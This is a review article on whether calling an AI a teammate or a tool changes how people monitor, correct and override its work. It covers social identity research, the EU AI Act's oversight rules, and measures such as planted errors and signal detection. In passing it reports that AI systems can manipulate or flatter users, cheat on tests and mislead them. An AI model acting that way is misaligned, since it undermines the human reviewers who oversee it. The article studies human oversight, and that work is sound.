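# Treating AI as an Ingroup or Outgroup: Effects on Human Oversight

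## What ingroup, outgroup and human oversight mean

An ingroup is a group that a person sees themselves as belonging to. An outgroup is one they see themselves as outside, even if there is no hostility. Since the 1970s, social psychologists have studied how this sorting affects the way people treat each other, and later researchers have asked whether it extends to computers, robots and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for someone somewhat independently). The answer matters for safety because a person is often the last check on what an AI system produces.

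*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way an AI is described affects how well working managers check its work. A finance manager, for example, might review a budget drafted by "an AI tool", or the same budget, with the same errors, drafted by "ALEX-3, your AI employee", a direct report on the department's organisational chart. The label made a difference only where the manager's own organisation already listed AI agents on its charts.

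### Social identity theory and the minimal group experiment

The usual account of why such a label could matter is social identity theory. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, the social psychologists Tajfel and Turner (1979) defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. Their theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves, and therefore of the groups that are part of their self-image. Because people can only rate a group by comparing it with another, they look for ways in which their own group is better.

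An older theory, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif developed partly from studies of boys at holiday camps, traced hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest, such as two teams competing for one prize. Tajfel and Turner accepted that such conflicts cause hostility, but the theory could not explain favouritism between groups that had nothing to compete for. Tajfel had found this favouritism in the minimal group experiment, which assigns people to groups on a trivial basis to test whether the label alone produces it.

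Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, an online summary, describes one version of the experiment. Schoolboys looked at 12 paintings by two "foreign painters". The experimenters then told each boy that his taste placed him in the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", but they actually assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing small sums of money between pairs of other boys whom he knew only by code number and group name. He could never award money to himself.

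Each choice was a row of 13 boxes, and each box held one amount for each of the two recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that the box at one end of a row gives 7 points to a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 to a boy in the other group. The middle box gives 13 to each, and the box at the far end gives 19 to the boy in the chooser's group and 25 to the other. A boy who wants the most for his own group picks 19 and 25. So does a boy who wants the largest combined total, since that box gives 44 points. Picking 7 and 1 gives his own group 12 fewer points than it could have had, which makes sense only if he wants his group to get more than the other.

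The boys favoured their own group. Tajfel and Turner reported that subjects cared more about the difference between the groups than about their own group's absolute gain, although fairness also influenced them strongly. A follow-up dropped the paintings and dots and openly assigned people to groups by coin toss. The favouritism remained, so the boys could not simply have been rewarding others who shared their taste.

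Critics objected that the experimenters had practically told the boys what to do, since someone given a group name and a booklet of payments will guess that he is supposed to use the name. Tajfel and Turner answered that very few subjects had any idea of the hypothesis when asked afterwards, and that those few did not always act on it. They added that if so slight a hint is enough to produce competition between groups, when it could as easily have produced an even split, then the ease of producing it needs explaining. That reply is fair, but learned norms could still explain much of the effect, and later evidence points that way. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report in *Minimal Group Effect* that a study in 20 countries found ingroup favouritism in every one, though its strength varied between societies. They also report that favouritism grows when experimenters make the group identity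 more salient and shrinks when they stress egalitarian values.

The experiment offers only suggestive evidence about the manager with the budget, because the boys handed out money and didn't check anyone's work. A person can be generous to a colleague and still read that colleague's figures closely. Tajfel and Turner also wrote that people must have taken a group membership into their own self-concept before it will affect them, and that being told by others that they belong is not enough. A company can easily put ALEX-3 on a chart, but the manager may still not feel that ALEX-3 is one of "us". Their definition of a group is also hard to apply to machines, because it describes a collection of individuals who see themselves as members. Studies of people and AI mostly use the human half of that definition and examine only how the person sees the group.

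In 1987, Turner and other colleagues proposed self-categorization theory to explain which of a person's many groups becomes prominent at a given moment. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, describes the theory's three levels of identity: the self as a human being, as a member of a group set against other human groups, and as an individual. As one level becomes more prominent, the others become less so. A category's prominence depends partly on its accessibility, meaning how readily it comes to mind, and partly on its fit. A category fits when the differences between its members and outsiders look large compared with the differences among its members, and when people behave as their group's stereotype would predict.

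Fit depends on who is being compared. In a meeting of four accountants and one software agent, the obvious division is between the people and the agent. If the same five meet an audit team from another firm, the agent may instead be grouped with the accountants. Once people adopt a category, they see its members, including themselves, less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the type, which Turner's group called depersonalization. Members also come to expect agreement from one another, which matters when one member is a machine that can be wrong.

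### Human oversight as a chain of acts

Human oversight means monitoring an AI's work, detecting its errors, and correcting, overruling, escalating or stopping it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and stress that someone must be responsible for it. That person needs enough understanding to recognise problems and enough control to act on them.

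Breaking oversight into separate acts is useful because group feeling could affect one act but not another. The right-hand column below lists possibilities, not findings.

| Act | The manager with the budget | Where group feeling could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads the draft, or skims it | A teammate's draft may seem to need less reading |
| Detect | Notices that two totals disagree | Someone who expects a colleague's figures to be right may read past the error |
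| Judge | Decides whether the mismatch is a mistake | A colleague may get the benefit of the doubt sooner than an outsider |
| Correct or overrule | Changes the figure or rejects the draft | Overruling a teammate may feel like a slight; rejecting an outsider's work may come too easily |
| Escalate | Passes the draft to another reviewer before approving it | The manager may regard a team member's work as not theirs alone to answer for |
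| Stop | Takes the system out of use | Loyalty may delay the decision, and hostility may hurry it |

Some of these could run the other way. A manager whose results depend on ALEX-3's performance, which psychologists call interdependence, has a good reason to watch it more closely. Performing an act of oversight more often also does not always mean better oversight. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who caught fewer errors under the "AI employee" label also asked for additional review more often, so counting only escalations would have made their oversight look stronger.

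Overruling an AI can also be a mistake. A manager who rewrites correct figures because a machine produced them is under-relying on it, while one who approves wrong figures is over-relying. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as intervening on wrong outputs while relying on correct ones. The important measure is calibration, or how closely a person's reliance follows the AI's actual reliability. Reliance here means what a person does with an output, not what they say about trusting the system. A manager may report warm feelings about ALEX-3 and still check its budget line by line.

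### Three senses in which an AI can be "one of us"

An AI can be on a person's own team, as ALEX-3 is, or as a robot is when it plays on one side in a laboratory game. Being assigned to the team makes it a member, usually together with a shared result. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) summarises earlier research in which people favoured ingroup robots over outgroup robots, much as they do with humans, but favoured their human teammates more than their robot ones.

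An AI can carry the markers of a human group, such as a nationality, race or political party, without being on anyone's team. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, asked people to rate a humanoid robot that supposedly belonged either to their own nation or to another. The robot was called "Armin" in one case and "Arman" in the other, and participants preferred the robot from their own country, as The Psychologist reported. Faces and voices can work in the same way. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) varied the apparent race and gender of an AI interviewer in a simulated job interview to see how fair people thought the process was. In these cases the group is an ordinary human one, and people may be applying their existing attitudes about it to the machine.

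The remaining sense contrasts AI as a category with humanity. Someone who fears that machines will replace accountants is thinking in these terms, and would see ALEX-3 as part of the outgroup whichever department it belongs to. In self-categorization theory, this is the level at which people see themselves as human beings. Hornsey's description of that level includes no opposing group, but AI could be one.

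One system can be a colleague, have a local name, and belong to a category that the user sees as a threat, all at the same time. If Turner's group was right that one level of identity becomes less prominent as another becomes more so, the same manager could treat ALEX-3 as a teammate one day and, after reading about layoffs, as a competitor the next. An experiment on national names is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a machine teammate, and a survey about AI and jobs is weak evidence of how they would respond to either a local name or a machine teammate.

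All three differ from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine. A person can find a chess program cunning and proud and still want it to lose, or think of an invoice-matching script as "ours" without seeing anything human in it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes social categories from impressions of traits such as warmth and competence. It cites an experiment in which those impressions predicted which artificial agents people preferred, beyond what the agents' performance predicted.

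Group membership and anthropomorphism influence each other, which is why studies have trouble separating them. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt treated anthropomorphism as a possible result of group membership, and asked whether people would see more of a mind in a robot from their own nation. Fraune asked the reverse, whether making robots more humanlike would narrow the gap between robot and human teammates. In commercial products the two usually appear together. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), drawing on Seaborn's *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (2025), lists names and words such as "we" and "us" among the cues that can set off ingroup and outgroup thinking, and suggests that designers can use them to make an agent more appealing. A name is also a human trait. When a firm renames its budgeting software ALEX-3 and calls it an employee, it changes both the software's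 group and how human it seems, and any change in the manager's behaviour could come from either.

### Why the question matters in 2026

As AI produces more first drafts, people spend more time reviewing, correcting and approving them. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said its leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate. The sample came from a professional expert network, so the figures may not hold for firms in general. Vendors encourage this way of presenting AI. Wiles and colleagues quote Amazon's call-centre business promoting "intelligent teammates".

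Lawmakers are relying on human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated 27 July 2026), overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

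These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a deadline of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

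Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It does not mention group feeling. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Calling a system an employee is part of that context, and the firm that uses the system often makes that choice.

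## Why group membership could change how people check an AI

Renaming a budgeting program "ALEX-3, your AI employee" does not change the errors in its budgets. If managers catch fewer errors after the renaming, the label must have changed what they expect of the program, how responsible they feel for its work, or how awkward it seems to question it. Theories of group behaviour predict all three changes, and also some that would make managers check more.

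### A model of the decision to check

A simple model, an illustration made for this reference, shows how small changes in attitude could matter. A person checks a piece of work when

p × L × r > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the work contains an error, L is the loss if the error gets through, r is the share of the blame the person feels would be theirs, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Nobody has tested the model, and the numbers below are invented.

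Suppose a manager thinks a draft budget has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cause a loss of 100 units. The manager feels 60% responsible for it, and checking takes 4 units of effort. The expected loss, weighted by responsibility, is 0.10 × 100 × 0.6 = 6, which is more than 4, so the manager checks. If the same draft comes from a trusted teammate, the manager might put the chance of error at 8% and feel only 45% responsible. The weighted loss is then 3.6, and the manager doesn't check. The manager would still check if only the chance of error fell (4.8) or only the responsibility fell (4.5). A label therefore matters most to people who were close to skipping the check. If the loss were 1,000 units, this manager would check under either label.

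Challenging a colleague can also be unpleasant, which adds to c. The manager faces this only after finding something to challenge, so the unpleasantness is weighted by the chance of that happening. If it amounts to 25 units and the manager expects a 10% chance of having to make a challenge, c rises by 2.5 to 6.5. Because this is more than 6, even the manager with the original beliefs now skips the check, without trusting the AI any more or feeling any less responsible.

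The firm bears the whole loss, so checking is worthwhile for it whenever the true error rate is above 4%. A manager who feels 60% responsible starts checking only when they estimate the rate at 6.7%, and one who feels 45% responsible starts at 8.9%. Even managers who know the exact error rate would check too little by the firm's standard.

In the model, a check is all or nothing and always finds the error, whereas real reviewers skim. The model also covers only the decision to check, and a person who checks can still approve a wrong figure or replace a correct one.

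### How a teammate could get less checking

People may assume that a member of their own group is competent and means well, which would lower p. These assumptions correspond to two kinds of trust described in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026). Performance-based trust rests on a system's reliability and competence, and relationship-based trust rests on its apparent sincerity and ethics. Goodwill is a poor reason to skip checking arithmetic, since a well-meaning colleague can still add wrongly. It matters more when the concern is deception, and Matthews and colleagues note that current AI systems can manipulate people, flatter them and cheat on tests.

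If a teammate label works by making people assume the AI is competent, reviewers who see that label should estimate a lower error rate before they have seen any work. The assumption could also be hard to correct. Matthews and colleagues describe a kind of overtrust in which people accept a system's statements uncritically and stop discussing them with it. A manager who has stopped asking ALEX-3 about its figures gets little of the evidence that would show the trust was misplaced.

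A different prediction is that some people will notice an error but say nothing because they worry about how a challenge will be received. They are more likely to worry about colleagues' reactions than the AI's, although a system that replies in a friendly voice might make some hesitate. If the head of finance has introduced ALEX-3 as a valued new member of the department, criticising it in a meeting may sound like criticism of the head of finance. Managers would then correct errors more readily in private.

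Group loyalty can also encourage dissent. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) argue in *Socially-Minded Intelligence* that a member who goes against a mistaken consensus may help the group avoid groupthink, in which people hold back criticism because they want to agree. A manager who cares about the team's results might therefore challenge ALEX-3 more often than an indifferent one. Much depends on whether the team sees criticism as help or as disloyalty, and calling the AI a teammate doesn't determine which.

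Sharing a task can also spread responsibility for it, which lowers r. This is one explanation of social loafing, and later experiments examine whether it happens when a machine has already checked the work. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described the problem in their own use of large language models. One user-experience researcher said that once the model starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Participants still liked brainstorming with the model as a partner, because the output was provisional and a person clearly made the final judgement. Uncertainty about ownership also made them hesitate, because they saw a risk to their reputation, so for some people it might be a reason to check more.

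Matthews and colleagues describe an air traffic control simulation that gives more direct evidence about behaviour. People were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that were more humanlike and lower in rank, and these features encouraged a sense of shared responsibility for the team's failures. The simulation doesn't show whether people checked the recommendations less, or whether the ones they accepted were wrong.

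### What happens when the teammate fails

The black sheep effect predicts that favoritism toward a teammate will reverse once the teammate does badly. José Marques and other social psychologists described the effect in the 1980s as people's tendency to judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider. One explanation, from social identity theory, is that a bad member harms the group's image in a way an outsider doesn't, and condemning that member helps protect it.

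The theory predicts that people will check ALEX-3 little at first, then criticise it more harshly after a visible error than they would an outside system that made the same error. For this to happen, the manager must notice the error, which is less likely if the label has already reduced checking, and must see ALEX-3 as enough of a member for its failure to reflect on the department. Even then, harsh criticism might not improve oversight, because a team can denounce a system in a meeting and go on skimming its drafts. A later section covers an experiment that tested the effect with robots.

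The perfect automation schema offers a competing explanation for why people turn against a machine after an error. It holds that people expect a tool to work with almost no errors when they use it properly, so even an occasional failure damages their trust. Matthews and colleagues connect this expectation with seeing an AI as a tool. People know that colleagues make mistakes, so calling an AI a teammate might soften their reaction to an error, whereas the black sheep effect predicts that it would make the reaction harsher.

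### How people might treat an outgroup AI

Suspicion raises p, the perceived chance of error. If the manager in the model thought an outside system had a 15% chance of being wrong, the expected loss would be 9 and the check would be well worth making. This vigilance is useful as long as it only leads to checking. A vigilant reviewer who finds the figures are right approves them and loses only the time spent checking.

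People may also reject an outsider's correct work, which is under-reliance. Researchers can't distinguish this from vigilance by counting rejections alone, because both raise the count. They also need to know which outputs are right and which are wrong.

Some people may avoid the system altogether. According to Matthews and colleagues, research on older automation suggests that operators who disagree with a machine commonly neglect it and rely on their own judgement. They lose the machine's help when it is right, and the chance to learn when to rely on it. Someone who never opens ALEX-3's drafts will never approve a wrong one, so this person would score very well as an overseer in a study that counted only over-reliance.

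Intergroup threat theory, which the psychologist Walter Stephan and colleagues developed to explain prejudice, suggests why people might respond in these ways. It distinguishes realistic threats to a group's safety, jobs or resources from symbolic threats to its values and identity. Matthews and colleagues report that people appear to see both in autonomous robots, as threats to human safety and well-being and to human uniqueness. An accountant who fears losing a job to ALEX-3 has a reason to look for its mistakes, but also to overrule it when it is right. An accountant who fears that it makes accountancy less special may be most reluctant to accept its best work. People also resist taking orders from robots, partly because they doubt that a robot can be a legitimate authority, so a system that assigns tasks may provoke more hostility than one that drafts budgets.

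A label meant to bring an AI into the group can have the opposite effect. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warned that employees might resist the word "teammate" or feel that their organisation was devaluing them. By contrast, Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta concluded that presenting a highly capable AI as a teammate can improve how people perceive it, though neither this conclusion nor Harris-Watson's warning is about error detection.

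### Whether people treat computers as people

All these predictions are based on research on human groups. The main reason to think they apply to AI is the "computers are social actors" thesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1990s. They argued that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers that give social cues, such as language. People do this largely out of habit, even though they know a computer is not a person. If the thesis is right, a manager could treat ALEX-3 as a colleague without believing that it is one.

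Matthews and colleagues cite a study of more than 200,000 conversations with language models in which users drifted from machine-oriented to human-oriented language. This fits the thesis, but how people talk to a machine is weak evidence of how they oversee it.

The opposing view is that people put machines in a separate category with its own expectations. One example is the perfect automation schema, in which people expect a machine to be almost free of error, as they wouldn't expect a human accountant to be. A dog can also belong to a team without anyone taking it for a person. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that researchers who accept machine teammates often point to search and rescue teams of people and dogs. A handler can be loyal to a dog without expecting it to do everything a human teammate can.

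An experiment could compare the two views by giving a human and an AI the same group label. Nass's thesis predicts that the label will affect checking in roughly the same way for both, and more strongly as the AI gives more social cues. If people put machines in their own category, the effect should differ between the two, however fluently the AI talks. People may also move between these ways of seeing an AI. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a decision aid may come to seem more humanlike as it refers to past work with its user, and that clumsy social behaviour can make it seem less so. A half-hour experiment could miss either change.

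### Should designers build tools or teammates?

If people check an AI less carefully when they see it as part of their group, designing it as a tool might seem safest. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute over that choice to two computing pioneers. J. C. R. Licklider imagined in 1960 that people would think with a computer as they do with a colleague, and in 1962 Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system for extending a person's own abilities.

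The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known modern advocate of treating computers as tools. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, he accepts that people respond socially to humanlike computers, but calls it "Nass's fallacy" to conclude from this that designers should make computers humanlike. Nass himself came to argue, with Victoria Groom, that "robots fail as teammates", because calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect a human performance that it can't give.

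Shneiderman's first concern is responsibility. Computers are never legally or morally accountable, so he wants language that keeps people in charge. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to replace a term for "unmanned" aircraft with "remotely piloted vehicles". The legal point is sound, but a manager who is fully accountable for a budget may still feel only half responsible for it, and in the model, checking depends on how responsible people feel. The new name might have made crews feel more responsible, but Shneiderman doesn't compare how they behaved before and after the change.

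His argument about design is more relevant to oversight. He thinks the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people when a computer could do something more useful. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators written descriptions of what its camera saw, although they would have learned more, and faster, from the picture itself. An operator who sees the picture can also notice when the robot has misread the scene, which is hard to tell from the robot's description. This is a strong argument for showing people the evidence, but a weaker one against the word "teammate", since a designer could call the robot a teammate and still show operators the picture. Calling it a "tool" wouldn't prevent automation complacency either, since that can develop around any machine that usually works.

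*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the dispute, finds that supporters of the tool metaphor often merge the idea that technology should support people, not replace them, with the idea that an AI must behave like a human in all important respects to count as a collaborator. Rescue dogs show the difference, because they support people and many who work with them consider them team members, even though the dogs behave nothing like human colleagues. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni goes further in *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, and calls it a mistake to describe AI as a partner, because people have to consider a human partner's feelings, while with an AI only the answers matter. If people took that attitude, they would feel no social pressure against challenging an AI.

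Another weakness of the tool metaphor is that it hides the risk that an AI might mislead its user. Someone checking a calculator looks for a malfunction and has no reason to wonder whether it is trying to please. *Do we have to train AI as a creature in order to use it as a tool?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a warning from the AI safety researcher known as Davidad that "tools don't lie to you but creatures do." The post argues in reply that digital education can teach people about lying while they continue to see AI as a tool. That may work, but people would have to remember a danger that the metaphor doesn't suggest.

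Supporters of teaming often mean something more modest than a humanlike colleague. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, want developers to choose and build AI capabilities so that systems are competent at teamwork. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* says that viewing AI as a prospective teammate does not imply humanlike agency, and calls for clear lines of authority between people and machines. It also lists diffusion of responsibility among the harms of deploying AI without a theory of how people will work with it. Shneiderman worries about the same harm but recommends against calling AI a teammate.

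Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone distinguished teamwork skills from team membership. A system that behaves predictably and explains what it is doing is easier to oversee, whatever people call it. But *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* quotes an influential definition from O'Neill and colleagues, under which a human-AI team exists only if people recognise the AI as a team member. By that definition, a teaming design succeeds only if people see the AI as a teammate, and that perception might lead them to check it less.

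Teaming could also change the form of oversight. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a maintenance system that joins a meeting, justifies a warning it has issued and helps to discuss the options. Oversight then becomes a critical discussion with the system as a new team member, and a human makes the final decision. This relies on people being willing to argue back, but they may hold back to avoid social friction. A system can also argue well for a wrong answer. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that often increases trust without improving decisions. The review still favours more active AI teammates, with people and AI negotiating who has authority as circumstances change. This could make it harder to know who was supposed to catch a given error.

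*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that people act as handlers of military AI systems. Handlers would view the systems as agents they work with, whether or not they are agents, and treat them with respect and care. They would give the orders, bear the responsibility, and take part in repairs to learn why a system went wrong. In the model's terms, this arrangement is meant to keep r high while allowing some fellow feeling. Respect and care could still make a handler slower to suspect a fault, and that possibility needs testing.

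The dispute continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The words "more" and "like" in the title make the choice a matter of degree, which suits systems that have some features of both tools and teammates.

### Different disagreements may need different resolutions

Matthews and colleagues focus on how a person sees an AI when they disagree with it, rather than on what the AI should be. They theorize that people who see the AI as an advanced tool treat the disagreement as technical and settle it by examining data and methods. Those who see it as a humanlike partner may treat the disagreement as one between conflicting accounts of what is happening, or as one about status and roles. Settling that kind of disagreement requires some understanding of the other side's perspective and trust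 in its intentions.

For technical disagreements, they use the Brunswik lens model, which describes a judgement as a weighted combination of cues. In a hypothetical example, the manager and ALEX-3 are forecasting travel costs. The manager gives staff numbers a weight of 0.6, ALEX-3 gives them 0.3, and past records support 0.5. Showing both sets of weights reveals where the two differ. Averaging them gives 0.45, which is closer to the right value than either weight because the two err in opposite directions. But averaging can't settle whether costs rose because staff were careless or because a client moved abroad. One of those explanations fits the evidence better, and a manager who hears the first as an accusation may stop looking at the evidence.

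Their own experiment gave the theory some unexpected support. Participants judged whether simulated urban scenes contained a threat, and a robot partner usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot in a scripted dialogue, and in one condition they also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its view. Control groups received a single explanatory message or a statement of the robot's good intentions. The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but found the opposite. They suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas people who saw it as a tool could tolerate its mistakes on a difficult task.

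That explanation came after the result, and others are possible. For example, the dialogue may have given participants more of the robot's reasoning to disagree with. Less compromise is also not necessarily worse oversight, because it helps whenever the robot is wrong. The theory is about reaching agreement, but an overseer sometimes has to disagree. If ALEX-3 has added a column incorrectly, the right total isn't halfway between its answer and the manager's. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary and consider its predictions about humanlike partners more tentative than the rest.

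### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

Several of the mechanisms predict the same drop in errors caught, so the drop alone can't show which mechanism caused it. For each mechanism, the table lists an experimental change that would help isolate it.

| Mechanism | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed competence | Tell all reviewers the AI's true error rate | The label stops affecting how much they check |
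| Assumed goodwill | Include both honest slips and errors that benefit the AI's maker | The teammate label mainly hides the self-serving errors |
| Social cost of a challenge | Let reviewers correct errors privately | Reviewers correct errors that they would not raise in public |
| Shared responsibility | Name one person in advance who will answer for errors | That person checks equally under either label |
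| Black sheep effect | Show the same serious error by an ingroup AI and an outgroup AI | Judgement of the ingroup AI becomes harsher |
| Perfect automation schema | Show the same error under "tool" and "teammate" labels | Trust falls further for the tool |
| Outgroup vigilance | Mix correct and incorrect outputs | Reviewers catch more errors and accept as many correct outputs |
| Outgroup rejection | Mix correct and incorrect outputs | Reviewers reject more correct outputs |
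| Avoidance | Make use of the AI optional | People leave the outgroup AI unused |

Researchers also need to record what people noticed separately from what they reported, because a manager who never opened the sheet with the error and one who saw it and kept quiet produce the same final budget. Researchers could distinguish the two by logging which files each manager opened, or by asking each one privately afterwards whether anything had looked wrong.

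The extra requests for review in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues fit a weaker sense of personal responsibility better than a belief that the "AI employee" was more competent. Managers who thought it was more competent would have had less reason to send its work to someone else. However, managers who felt unsure how to judge an AI employee's work might also have asked for more reviews.

Any such experiment also has to hold the AI's track record constant. People monitor a machine less after a long run of correct output even if they feel no loyalty to it, so researchers need to compare a teammate and a tool that have each been right, for example, fifty times.

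## How studies measure monitoring, reliance and override

An experiment can separate these mechanisms only if researchers record what people do with an AI's work. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust the AI, which is easier but reveals little about oversight.

### Trust questionnaires

Trust questionnaires measure how far people agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system". According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the widely used Trust in Automated Systems Scale, such measures are popular because they are available and easy to use. The review also warns that altering a scale's components can undermine its validation. A researcher who changes "this system" to "my AI teammate" for an experiment on group membership runs that risk.

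Even a sound scale measures attitudes, which predict behaviour only loosely. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier research and found that the average correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it was "quite low". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

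Circumstances explain some of the gap between trust and reliance. A manager who distrusts ALEX-3 may still approve its draft because the deadline is an hour away. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and noted that people may also trust a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

### Planted errors, precision and recall

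How often people accept an AI's output is a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't show how well they oversee the AI unless researchers also know which outputs were wrong. A manager who approves 90 lines of a 100-line budget written by an AI has done well if the other 10 were the only wrong ones, and badly if all 100 were right. The AI also has to make some mistakes during the experiment. Otherwise, nobody can over-rely on it, and someone who approves everything without reading it gets a perfect score.

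The usual solution is to plant errors, which takes some care. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test they are developing to measure how well people work with AI. They told a language model to state a falsehood about the candidate's documents, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the intended error. They now let the model write its draft normally, then use code to insert types of error that are common in machine-written summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions.

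Suppose a budget contains 20 planted errors, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, flag the items they think are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 12 | 7 |
| Real errors among them | 9 | 6 |
| Precision | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
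| Recall | 9/20 = 0.45 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Ben has the higher precision, but he missed 14 errors, while Ana missed 11. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't score well by doing well on only one. If the budget also contained 100 correct items, someone who flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.17 and an F1 of 0.29.

Wiles and colleagues used F1, calculated across all the documents a manager reviewed, as their main measure of review quality. A low F1 doesn't show why a reviewer did badly, though. Ben may be worse at recognising errors, or he may only be less willing to flag an item he has doubts about. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, separates these explanations. It compares the hit rate, which is the same as recall, with the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that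 the reviewer flags. The ability to tell errors from correct items is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. With 100 correct items in the budget, Ana's false-alarm rate is 3% and Ben's is 1%. Her d′ is about 1.76 and his is about 1.80, so Ben is about as good as Ana at telling errors from correct items. But he needs stronger evidence before he flags an item. In signal detection theory, this threshold is the criterion.

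If a teammate label made managers reluctant to complain, it would shift their criterion, and encouraging them to speak up might be enough to correct it. If the label made them skim, it would lower their sensitivity, and encouragement wouldn't help because they would never have seen the errors. Suspicion of an outgroup AI would shift the criterion toward complaining more readily. Peh and colleagues note that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion, so they place true but surprising statements beside the errors and also score whether candidates leave the true statements alone.

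The number of planted errors matters too. In a simplified version of a formula that Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer should flag an item when the evidence fits an error better than it fits a correct item by at least this factor:

(correct items / wrong items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose missing an error is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. If one item in 10 is wrong, a reviewer should flag an item whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong item than from a correct one (9 × 1/9 = 1). If one item in 100 is wrong, the evidence must be more than 11 times as likely to come from a wrong item (99 × 1/9 = 11). An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, where errors may be rare.

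*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Researchers must then decide which outputs are unfair before they can count hits, the unfair outputs that a person correctly flags. This is harder than locating an error they planted themselves, such as a wrong total.

### Switching to the AI's answer

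In many experiments, the AI gives advice instead of a draft. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Without the initial answer, researchers couldn't tell whether someone who agreed with the AI had relied on it or would have reached the same answer alone.

The switching rate is how often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI. If a manager first estimates travel costs at $100,000, sees ALEX-3's estimate of $140,000 and settles on $110,000, the weight is 0.25, because the manager moved a quarter of the way towards ALEX-3's estimate.

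Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Suppose Cara and Dev each disagree with an AI on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 10 of them. Cara switches to the AI's answer 8 times when it is right and twice when it is wrong. Dev switches 5 times in each case. Both have a switching rate of 50%, but only Cara is telling good advice from bad.

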